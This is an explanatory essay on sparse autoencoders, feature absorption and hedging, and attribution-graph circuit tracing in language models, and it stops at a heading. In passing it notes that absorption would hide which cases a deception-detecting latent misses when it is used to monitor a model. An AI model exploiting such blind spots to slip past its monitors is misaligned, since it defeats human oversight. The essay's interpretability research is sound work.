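# Are sparse, independent features a valid unit for explaining language models?

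## What it means to explain a model by sparse features

To explain a language model's output, many researchers divide its internal state into parts called sparse features. "Sparse" means that only a few of them are active at any moment. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. These researchers assume that a state of thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything alone, is roughly a sum of a few meaningful features, and that a person can learn what each feature does and then follow the features through the model.

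### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. At each layer and token position, it holds a vector of numbers called the activation. Current models are mostly transformers, in which a running vector at each position, the residual stream, passes through all the layers. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position separately. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the input token's vector and everything that earlier components added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

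A single neuron, which is one number in the hidden layer of an MLP, often responds to unrelated kinds of text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. This makes the neuron a poor unit for explaining a model, even though it is the obvious one to study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early demonstration of the sparse-feature method at the AI company Anthropic, describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers) and Korean text.

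A feature is a property that the model represents and uses, such as "this text is French". In the usual account, called superposition, a model stores more features than its activation has dimensions. The features cannot each have their own neuron, or even a direction perpendicular to all the others, so their directions must overlap. This can work because most features are absent from most text, so they rarely interfere with one another. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), the interference behaves like unstructured noise when features are sparse and only weakly correlated.

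Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and that polysemantic neurons do not prove it. A toy calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows why. It has four mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron has the lower loss, so training favours it even though nothing is in superposition.

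### An activation as a sum of latents

If neurons are the wrong axes, better ones may exist. Bricken and colleagues write an activation x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant offset, each d is a direction of length one, and each f is the strength of that direction on this token. Nearly all the strengths are zero. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns the directions and computes the strengths; its training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active parts. Each learned unit is a latent, and the vector it adds to the reconstruction is its decoder direction. A latent is meant to capture a feature. Whether it does is an empirical question, which is why the two need separate words.

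Suppose an activation has four numbers and the dictionary six latents, with no offset. On some token three latents are active:

| Latent | Strength | Decoder direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 2 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Recipe | 5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (3, 4, 0, 0) |
| Question | 5 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 3, 4) |
| Sum | | | (5, 4, 3, 4) |

The first number in the activation is 5, of which 2 comes from the French latent and 3 from the recipe latent. Nobody could tell from the 5 alone how French the text is, but the decomposition separates the two contributions. Real decompositions are far larger and always leave some of the activation unreconstructed. Bricken and colleagues, for example, trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on an MLP layer of 512 neurons.

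### The case for features, and the strong feature hypothesis

The argument for splitting activations into parts is that the space of possible internal states grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Bricken and colleagues saw no way to understand that space unless it breaks into "independent components, each of which we can understand on its own". For example, ten parts with ten settings each have ten billion joint settings, but only a hundred settings to describe if each part is taken separately. This works only if the description of one part stays true whatever the other nine are doing.

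It was an open question from the start whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic, but they thought that finding similar features in different models suggested that features have some existence beyond a single model.

A bolder view became common alongside this one. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Smith (2024) tried to define it in order to argue against it. Smith worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote for himself. He separates a weak claim, that models represent some or many of their features as directions, from a strong one, that they represent all or nearly all of them this way. To the strong claim he adds an assumption that often accompanies it, that each direction stands for something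 a person can understand in isolation. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model, and one could check the model for safety by going through the list.

Smith accepted the weak claim. Against the strong package he had several objections.

A dictionary may list more features than the model uses. If a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape, a dictionary with room to spare might learn nine latents, one for each combination, instead of the model's six. The longer list would then mean a worse understanding of the model. Another problem is that some variables have a function but no outward meaning. A program needs its loop counter, but the counter matches nothing in the input or the output. If a language model had a similar variable, examples of text on which it is active would not reveal its role. Smith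 also reported that, in his own work on small Pythia models, some latents marked singular and plural within one grammatical circuit but seemed to have narrower roles over the whole dataset. A latent's meaning may therefore depend on where the model uses it.

His deepest objection, which he took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can act on something without representing it anywhere. A chess program may prefer one move to another because of the result of a search two hundred moves deep, even if no direction inside the program represents that reason.

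Apart from the Pythia case, these are thought experiments. They show that the strong hypothesis could fail, but not how much of a trained language model it fails for. One reader replied that existing techniques could not distinguish a false strong hypothesis from a true one whose features people can't understand. Smith answered that a structure with a clear function in the computation, but no good description in terms of single directions, would count against the hypothesis. In a later review of the post, Smith thought he should have called it "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong". He asked how a feature understands a concept, if a model understands the concept by activating that feature. This regress is a problem only for the version of the hypothesis in which features carry human meanings. He found a version that makes no claim about meaning more defensible, though he doubted it too.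 He still regarded SAEs as useful for exploration and as an approximation.

### Four meanings of "independent"

Much of the disagreement turns on what it would take for the components to be independent. The word has at least four meanings here.

- Two latents are statistically unrelated if knowing that one is active gives no information about whether the other is.
- They are geometrically perpendicular if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, the cosine of the angle between them, is 0.
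- They are additive in effect if removing both changes the output by the sum of the two changes that come from removing each alone.
- They are separately understandable if a person can state when one is active and what it does without mentioning the other.

None of these guarantees the rest. A latent for French and a latent for accented letters could have perpendicular directions and still be active on many of the same tokens. Conversely, whether a text is French may be unrelated in the data to whether it is a recipe, but the two directions in the table above have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Some overlap is unavoidable there, since six directions in a four-dimensional space can't all be perpendicular.

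Whether the effects of removing latents add up depends on what the model does next. Suppose a neuron in the next layer adds the strengths of the French and question latents and outputs only the amount above 6. With both present, the total is 7 and the output is 1. Removing either latent, or both, lowers the output to 0. The separate losses therefore sum to 2, but the joint loss is 1, even though the two directions are perpendicular. If the output is instead the first number of the activation, removing the French latent lowers it by 2, removing the recipe latent lowers it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 5, so the effects add exactly even though the directions overlap. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) proves that effects always add if the rest of the computation is affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. A transformer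 is not affine, so effects on its output may not add up even though the SAE's reconstruction is a sum.

Additivity doesn't make a part intelligible either. If the continuation is affine, any set of directions has additive effects, including arbitrary blends of the French and recipe directions that nobody could name. Some intelligible parts also have effects that don't add. A reader understands "not" and "good" separately, but the effect of "not good" on a model's guess about the tone of a review is hardly the sum of their individual effects.

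### Three meanings of "interaction"

If features are not independent, they interact, and this word too covers different things.

An overlap interaction is the cross-term between two latents' contributions within one reconstruction. In the table, the squared lengths of the three contributions are 4, 25 and 25, which add up to 54, but the squared length of their sum is 66. The difference of 12 comes from the overlap of French and recipe (twice 2 × 5 × 0.6). *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) adopts a purely geometric definition from earlier work on toy models, in which two features interfere whenever their directions are not perpendicular. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) also takes into account co-activation, which occurs when both latents are active on the same token. A pair that is never co-active has zero interference at any angle. For latents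 that are simply on or off, this measure is the cosine similarity times the probability of co-activation, so two latents with a cosine of 0.6 that are both active on one token in a hundred have an interference of only 0.006.

A causal link exists when changing one latent changes another further on in the model. Finding one requires an intervention. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) use ablation. They subtract one latent's contribution from the output of an MLP, then check whether a target latent in the residual stream after that layer moves by at least two of its own standard deviations.

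Two latents have a non-additive effect when their joint effect on the output differs from the sum of their separate effects, as with the neuron that passes on only what exceeds 6. Detecting such an effect takes at least four measurements of the output: with both latents, with each alone, and with neither.

Overlap, causal influence and non-additive interaction between latents can occur separately. The French and recipe latents overlap within one activation, but neither causes the other. A French latent might causally raise a later latent for French articles in strict proportion, without any non-additive interaction. The French and question latents combine non-additively without overlapping.

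Studies nonetheless often measure one of these and get cited for another, or offer a correlation as evidence about a cause. As Droste and colleagues point out, the cosine similarity of two decoder directions measures whether two latents write in similar directions, not whether they are active on the same tokens or whether one changes the other. It is still a tempting guide to which latents influence which, because computing it requires only the SAE's weights. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) describes a similar gap in how people choose latents, where "discovery is observational, yet use is interventional": they commonly rank latents by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour across ordinary prompts, then use the top-ranked ones to alter that behaviour.

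In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) trace many failures in the field to such mismatches, and complain that "feature" and "circuit" refer to different quantities in different papers. Their running example is refusal, when a model declines a harmful request. If activations at some layer predict refusal, refusal is decodable there. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result establishes the mechanism of refusal.

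### What a valid unit should do

Bricken and colleagues set three criteria for a decomposition. People should be able to interpret when each feature is active, they should be able to interpret its later effects in a way consistent with the first interpretation, and the features together should account for a significant portion of what the layer does. Later work has added criteria and made them more precise. Five tests matter in judging whether sparse features, or any rival, are a valid unit of explanation.

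- The unit should capture what the model uses. Information can be present in an activation without playing any part in the computation. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple autoencoder partly out of worry that stronger algorithms would recover features that the model itself cannot access.
- It should predict interventions. Someone who knows what a latent does should be able to say in advance what will happen when an experimenter removes or amplifies it, on new prompts as well as on those that suggested the description.
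- Units should combine simply. Perfect additivity is probably too much to ask of a nonlinear network, but if the effect of each latent depended on hundreds of others, the saving that motivated the decomposition would be gone.
- The set should survive a rerun of the method. If a second training run on the same data yields different latents that reconstruct the activations equally well, the first set has no special claim to be the model's own. Joshi and colleagues note that the usual evidence for an SAE supports only "a sparse basis that minimises reconstruction error", which need not be the only one.
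- The units should leave little out. A tidy account of the reconstructed part of an activation may miss whatever the model does with the rest.

These tests conflict with one another. A dictionary with one latent for every activation in the data would capture all of the data without explaining any of it. Smith credits this limiting case to Leo Gao of OpenAI. Cutting the dictionary down to a few hundred clear latents makes each one easier to study but leaves more out.

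## How autoencoder training builds in sparsity and independence

An SAE trains only on activations, with no feature labels, so what it learns depends on the data and the training loss. Many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, and the loss then strongly influences which one the SAE learns.

### From activation to reconstruction

The encoder comes first. It computes a strength for every latent:

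f = σ(Wx + b)

Each row of the matrix W is one latent's encoder direction. Multiplying by W measures how far the activation x points along each of these directions, b shifts the results, and σ sets most of them to zero. In the simplest design, σ is a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The decoder then adds the active latents' contributions to the constant offset to produce the reconstruction, x̂.

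A latent therefore has two directions, which need not be the same. The encoder direction determines when the latent is active, and the decoder direction determines what it contributes.

Training adjusts both, over hundreds of millions of tokens, to lower the average of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the strengths, and λ sets its weight. The decoder directions need a fixed length, or a penalty on their length, because training could otherwise halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would reduce the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction.

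The L1 penalty also weakens latents that should be active. If an activation is exactly 3 times one latent's direction, the loss is lowest at a strength of 3 − λ/2. Newer designs limit the number of active latents instead. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes the main ones. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest strengths on each token and zeroes the rest. BatchTopK keeps the largest strengths across a batch of tokens, K per token on average, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and usually penalizes the number of active latents.

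### The prior behind the penalty

The L1 loss has an exact statistical reading. Suppose someone knows the dictionary and wants the most probable strengths for a given activation. They assume that the activation is the reconstruction plus Gaussian noise with variance s² in every dimension. They also need a prior, an assumption about how probable each set of strengths is before anyone looks at the activation. Let it be that each strength comes independently from the same exponential distribution, with density proportional to e^(−νf). Bayes' rule then gives

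P(f | x) ∝ exp(−‖x − x̂‖² / 2s²) × e^(−νf₁) × e^(−νf₂) × …

The most probable strengths are those that minimise the negative logarithm of this expression. Multiplied by 2s², and without constants, that is

‖x − x̂‖² + 2s²ν(f₁ + f₂ + …)

which is the SAE loss with λ = 2s²ν. The penalty is a sum with one term per latent because the prior is a product with one factor per latent, and a product of this kind is what independence means. A prior that expected French and accented letters to occur together would need a term containing both strengths, and the loss has none.

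This reading comes from older work on images, and Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, worked it out for the current SAE designs:

| Design | Sparsity term in the loss | Implied prior on one token |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Sum of strengths | Every strength independent, with the same distribution |
| TopK | None | Every set of K latents equally likely |
| JumpReLU | Count of active latents | The count varies; every set of a given size equally likely |
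| BatchTopK | None | The count varies around K; every set of a given size equally likely |

JumpReLU's penalty on the number of active latents is also a sum with one term per latent, so its prior is a product, which treats the latents as independent. TopK makes latents dependent, because one active latent leaves only K − 1 places for the others on that token. BatchTopK allocates its places across a whole batch, so the dependence within one token is slight. None of the three methods favours any pair of latents over another.

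The prior allows correlated latents. Two latents can be active together on thousands of tokens if accurate reconstruction requires it. The penalty matters most when two dictionaries reconstruct the data equally well.

### Absorption

Suppose p and c are perpendicular directions of length one, where p represents "starts with S" and c represents the word "short". Every token with c also has p, but p often occurs without c. When both are present, the activation is p + c.

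A dictionary with one latent along p and one along c reconstructs this activation, p + c, with strengths 1 and 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. If the second latent instead points along the diagonal, (p + c)/√2, it reconstructs p + c by itself at a strength of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, and the second dictionary does no worse on other tokens because c never occurs alone.

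This saving requires the "starts with S" latent to be inactive on "short". Its encoder direction can achieve that by becoming p − c, because (p − c)·(p + c) = 0, while its decoder direction remains p. The latent now looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it doesn't activate on "short". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this absorption, because the specific latent has taken over the general one's contribution.

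They also proved that the cost falls at every step along a path from separate latents to full absorption. If δ is the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, the cost on p + c is 2 − δ. (Their proof lets the merged decoder direction grow longer than one, so the cost ends at 1. With the length fixed, it is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which also falls all the way, from 2 to 1.41.)

In a toy experiment with four perpendicular features, one present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each, their SAE recovered all four when the features occurred independently. When they made one of the rarer features occur only together with the common one, absorption affected that pair but not the other two features. These rates imply that the two related features occur together on 5% of inputs, compared with 1.25% expected by chance. After absorption, the two latents are active on 20% and 5% of inputs and never together,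 compared with 1% expected by chance, so they are closer to independent than the features they are supposed to represent.

Absorption can happen even when the hierarchy is imperfect. When the rarer feature came with the common one 95% of the time, the common feature's latent still weakened from 1.00 to 0.67 on inputs that had both. Absorption also happened in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, because merging two latents frees a place for a third and so lowers the reconstruction error.

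The nine latents for coloured shapes that Smith imagined follow from the same calculation, since "red triangle" adds 1.41 to the sparsity penalty as one latent and 2 as two. Colour and shape are independent in this example, but the nine latents that replace them are mutually exclusive and therefore not independent. When sparsity and independence conflict, training favours sparsity because the loss doesn't measure independence.

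### The first-letter experiments

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues needed a feature whose correct value is known for every token, so they chose the first letter. They mainly studied Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with about two billion parameters. They used SAEs with roughly 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for that model. Each prompt gave a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter the model had to supply.

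For comparison, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the letter from the activation. For each letter, they then found the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe. No SAE's latents performed as well as the probe. In SAEs with few active latents per token, the letter latents were usually right when active but missed many words, while in SAEs with many active latents, they missed few words but were often wrong when active.

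One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words beginning with S. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and misses, was 0.81 out of 1, but it was inactive on "short". A latent that responds to variants of the word "short" was active instead. This second latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it was active about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the probe's direction.

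Two ablations showed that the model used this contribution. Removing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other latent did. When the experimenters first deleted the part of the latent that lay along the probe direction, removing the rest had no significant effect. The model therefore relied on a letter direction for "short" even though the latent that appears to represent that direction did not activate, so the problem goes beyond how to label a latent.

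Their absorption rate is the share of correctly probed tokens on which every main latent for the letter is inactive and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, clearly has the largest effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and the rate rose with wider dictionaries and with fewer active latents. Using the same method, Bussmann and colleagues report a rate of 0.49 for a Gemma-2-2B BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents, of which 40 are active per token on average. The measure probably undercounts absorption, because it excludes cases where the main latent is only weakly active or where several latents absorb the letter together. It also stops working after layer 17, by which point attention has moved the letter to the position where the model answers.

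Splitting, which Bricken and colleagues had described earlier, is a milder distortion. One SAE had two latents for L, one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter. A researcher can find and combine both. With absorption, the exceptions look arbitrary, and the examples on which a latent is most active don't reveal them. Someone using a deception latent to monitor a model would not learn from those examples which cases it misses.

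### Dictionaries that are too narrow

Absorption gets worse as a dictionary widens, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that narrow dictionaries have a different defect, which comes from the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity term.

Suppose an SAE has a single latent for two features, p and c. On 30% of inputs p is present alone, and on 10% both are present. If the latent points exactly along p, it reconstructs p perfectly but never reconstructs c, for an average squared error of 0.10. If the latent's encoder and decoder both tilt about 17 degrees towards c, reconstruction is slightly worse when p is alone but much better when both are present, and the average error falls to about 0.07. Training therefore mixes some of c into the latent, which the paper calls hedging.

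Mixing features lowers an SAE's training loss because the features are correlated. In the paper's toy models, a single latent learned its own feature cleanly when the second feature was independent, although the constant offset absorbed some of the second. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent acquired a negative amount of the second, and a stronger L1 penalty did not help. A stronger penalty did remove the mixing when the features were only mildly and positively correlated. With two latents for two mildly correlated features, the SAE learned both correctly. But a latent for every feature is not always enough, since partial absorption still appeared in the earlier toy experiment where one feature came with another 95% of the time and each had its own latent. Language models also probably have more features than any dictionary trained so far has latents.

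To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of missing features, their decoder directions should change along the directions of the new latents. On Gemma-2-2B they did, by a large amount in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and the measured hedging stayed above zero in every SAE, up to 65,536 latents. In one case, a new latent for stylesheet links in web pages changed an existing latent for the HTML attribute "rel", which such links use. The small values in the wide SAEs may partly reflect ordinary drift during training, because the baseline was movement along random directions, and drift may follow the directions in which activations vary more than it follows random ones.

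### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues tried to remove absorption by changing the loss. Their Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries. For Gemma-2-2B there were five, the smallest made up of the first 2,048 latents, the next of the first 6,144, and the largest of all 65,536. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all five. The smallest dictionary has no specific latent for "short", so its general latent for words starting with S has to be active on that word too.

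With 40 active latents per token on average, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It represented each first letter with one latent instead of three. Its reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. The Matryoshka SAE was also clearly better at isolating a single concept, since removing the latents for one concept damaged the classifier for that concept without damaging the others.

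However, *Feature Hedging* points out that the inner dictionaries must hedge because they are narrow. Absorption subtracts the specific feature from the general latent's encoder direction, while hedging adds it, so Chanin and colleagues made the two effects cancel by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave nearly perfect latents. On Gemma-2-2B, multiplying the weight by 0.75 at each step inwards improved several scores over both the ordinary SAE and the standard Matryoshka SAE. But a single set of weights can't balance every pair of features, because the right weight depends on how often the features occur together.

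### Dependence from one token to the next

The loss sums over tokens as well as latents. By the same reasoning, Lubana and colleagues show that SAEs treat the latents' strengths on one token as independent of their strengths on every other token, with the same distribution at every position in a text. The same applies to the number of active latents.

In both text and activations, the statistics change with position, and each position depends on earlier ones. In two language models, the researchers estimated how many quantities are needed to describe the activations at each position. The number rose steadily as the text went on, but stayed almost flat in artificial data built to have constant statistics. The correlation between an activation and earlier ones also depended on the position. Up to 100 preceding activations accounted for as much as 80% of the variance in the current one.

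The mismatch is real, but the argument from the prior is limited because an SAE that handles one token at a time still has access to context. Attention heads have already brought information from earlier tokens into each activation. A latent for French can stay active throughout a French paragraph, although the loss doesn't reward this continuity. The fixed limit on active latents is a stronger constraint. If activations in some region vary in more directions than the SAE has active latents, no single set of that size can represent the whole region accurately. Neighbouring activations must then use different sets, which breaks up any smooth curve they form.

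The researchers propose Temporal Feature Analysis as a replacement. It splits each activation into two parts. An attention layer predicts one part from earlier activations, and an ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder handles the remainder. The method requires sparsity and assumes independence over time only for the remainder.

The method was trained on a billion tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations and explained 79% of the variance on web text, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. The predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction by length but explained only 17% of the variance on its own, compared with 66% for the remainder. The predictable part seems to be mostly slow-moving background. When the researchers divided the activations into slow-changing and fast-changing halves, the predictable part's similarity to the slow half was 0.75 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for ordinary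 SAEs.

Several qualitative results support the same conclusion. In stories, the predictable part was more similar within an event than across events. In the sentence "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb, the predictable part grouped the words by the correct reading, while ordinary SAE latents grouped them by the misleading one.

Much of this is unsurprising given the construction, because a code made by averaging over earlier tokens will change smoothly whether or not the model relies on it. The paper's intervention is better evidence. The researchers gave the model a long random walk over a network of nine words, from which it learned which words follow which. They then replaced the representation of the last word with that of another. Replacing the predictable part shifted the model's predictions to the new word's neighbours for four of the nine words, while replacing the other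 codes never worked. This supports the claim that the model uses some of this slow structure, but only on one artificial task and for fewer than half the words. The predictable part also doesn't have to be sparse, so it doesn't give people a short list of latents to read.

### What a better objective could repair

Absorption comes from the training loss. The absorbed dictionary scores better on that loss than the true one, so more data or longer training would only make the absorption more complete. The fall in absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 supports Bussmann and colleagues' view that such failures come from a short-sighted objective rather than a fundamental limit. The assumption that features are independent across tokens is also a choice, and Temporal Feature Analysis dropped it without reconstructing any worse.

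The training objective only partly explains hedging. A dictionary that is too small has to leave features out, and a better loss could at most keep those features from contaminating the remaining latents. Widening the dictionary helps, but nobody knows how many features a model has, so researchers can't tell when it is wide enough. A better loss may also not produce the same dictionary each time. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nested training does not guarantee the same latents from one run to the next.

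The hardest problem is that activation data alone cannot show which dictionary matches the model. In the example of p and c, both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, so more data would not help. An L1 penalty favors the merged latent and a Matryoshka loss favors the general one, but each choice is right only if the model works that way. For "short", the ablations gave independent evidence for the general latent because they measured how later layers used the letter direction. An objective computed only from activations cannot include that information, however well it is designed.

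## How features are linked into local circuits

Explaining an output requires knowing how latents affect one another, as well as which ones are active. The main tool for this is the attribution graph, which maps how the latents active on one prompt contribute to one another and to the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the current form in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), building on earlier work by Dunefsky and colleagues. According to Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts these graphs, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since worked together to replicate and extend this work.

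### Building the graph

SAE latents are hard to link because MLPs lie between them, and an MLP's neurons respond nonlinearly to many latents at once. A transcoder avoids this by predicting the MLP's output from its input as a sum of contributions from a few latents. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder direction for each. They trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

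Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, but 50% is still too low to use the replacement directly to study the original.

For a single prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and keep three things from that run:

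- the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws from each earlier one;
- the normalisation factors, by which the model divides the residual stream before a layer reads it;
- the error at each layer and position, which is the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's reconstruction.

The graph treats each error as a node of its own, with a fixed output and no inputs. With all three held constant, the path from one latent to the next is linear, and each edge has a simple formula:

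edge = a × (d · e)

Here a is the source latent's strength, d its decoder direction and e the target's encoder direction. For a cross-layer latent, d is the sum of its decoder directions for the layers before the target. If the source and target are at different positions, attention heads transform d along the way, and the edge is the sum over all such routes. The target's total input is the sum of its incoming edges.

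Suppose a "Texas" latent has strength 4 and its decoder direction has a dot product of 0.5 with the encoder direction of a "say Austin" latent. The edge from "Texas" to "say Austin" is then 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a "say a capital" latent contributes 3 and an error node contributes 1, the edges add up to exactly the total input, 6. If "say Austin" has a threshold of 5, it is active at strength 6. Removing "Texas" lowers the input to "say Austin" to 4 and switches it off, so its activation falls by 6 even though the edge was 2. An edge measures how much a source contributed to a latent's input, which can differ from how much the latent's activation would fall without that source.

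A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. The researchers rank nodes by their influence on the output along all paths and delete the least influential. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then group the remaining latents by hand into "supernodes" with a shared role. Grouping is necessary partly because latents are narrower than the concepts people care about. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed twelve test prompts with the word "during", but no single latent was active on all twelve. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate the grouping.

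The graph is local because its constants come from one prompt. Attention patterns, normalisation factors and errors change with the text, so the edge between two latents can differ on another prompt even if their activations are the same. The local model reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly on its own prompt, but only because the error nodes supply whatever the latents miss. A transcoder with no active latents would match just as well, since the error nodes would then contain every MLP's entire output. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Researchers need interventions to find out how far from that point the local model still resembles the original.

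### Dallas, Texas and Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could work out the state first and then its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

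The graph contains both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, "Dallas" latents feed "Texas" latents, which feed "say Austin" latents. Separately, "capital" latents feed "say a capital" latents, which also feed "say Austin." The shortcut consists of direct positive edges from "Dallas" to "Austin."

To test the graph, the researchers inhibited groups of latents in the original model by setting them to negative multiples of their normal strengths. They had chosen the groups and labels beforehand. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to give completions that were not capitals.

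They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph that went through California to Sacramento. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" latents and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The later layers therefore use the "Texas" group to choose the capital, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce this result. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some needed stronger activation.

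Part of the agreement between graph and experiment is guaranteed, because these experiments hold attention fixed and one latent's direct effect on another follows from the same dot product used to calculate the edge. The informative tests measure indirect effects, such as whether "Dallas" changes "say Austin" through "Texas", and especially effects on the model's output.

The interventions also changed whole groups of latents at once, often by exaggerated amounts, so they are better evidence for the two-step account than for any individual latent as a unit. One of the "Texas" latents responds to text about law and government in Texas. Its connection to law had no evident role here, though it might matter in another prompt. Someone who knew only the label "Texas law" would not have predicted what this latent does when the model answers a question about capitals.

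Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes.

### How much comes from error nodes

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores for how much of a graph its latents explain. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, with influential nodes counting for more. The replacement score is stricter, because it counts only influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens. They give both for one example prompt on the 18-layer model:

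| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Even in the better graph, 39% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. Nobody can interpret these nodes, and they have no inputs, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

The two scores differ because errors accumulate along a path. If a fifth of every node's input comes from errors, 64% of the influence along a two-step path is error-free, but only 41% along a four-step path. Much of the advantage of cross-layer graphs probably comes from their shorter paths, which averaged 2.3 steps instead of 3.7 on another example prompt.

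Shorter paths do not necessarily describe the model more accurately. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a path of length seven made entirely of "Copenhagen" latents, which the cross-layer graph reduced to latents in the first layer. The per-layer graph also had a chain of "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents reinforcing one another, which the cross-layer graph did not show. If the original model computes the answer through such a chain, the cross-layer graph describes it less accurately despite its better score.

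Pruning reduces completeness further. For a prompt about an acronym, the default pruning cut a graph from 236 nodes to 55 and lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

On unusual inputs, error nodes can outnumber features. One test prompt, written with scrambled capitals and spelling, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the request.

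Circuits built from SAE latents have the same problem. Sparse feature circuits, an earlier method that Marks and colleagues applied to subject-verb agreement, link SAE latents and include the SAEs' errors as nodes. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the SAE circuits researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, which is roughly the share of the model's task performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is fixed at its average. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

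### Whether the replacement works the same way

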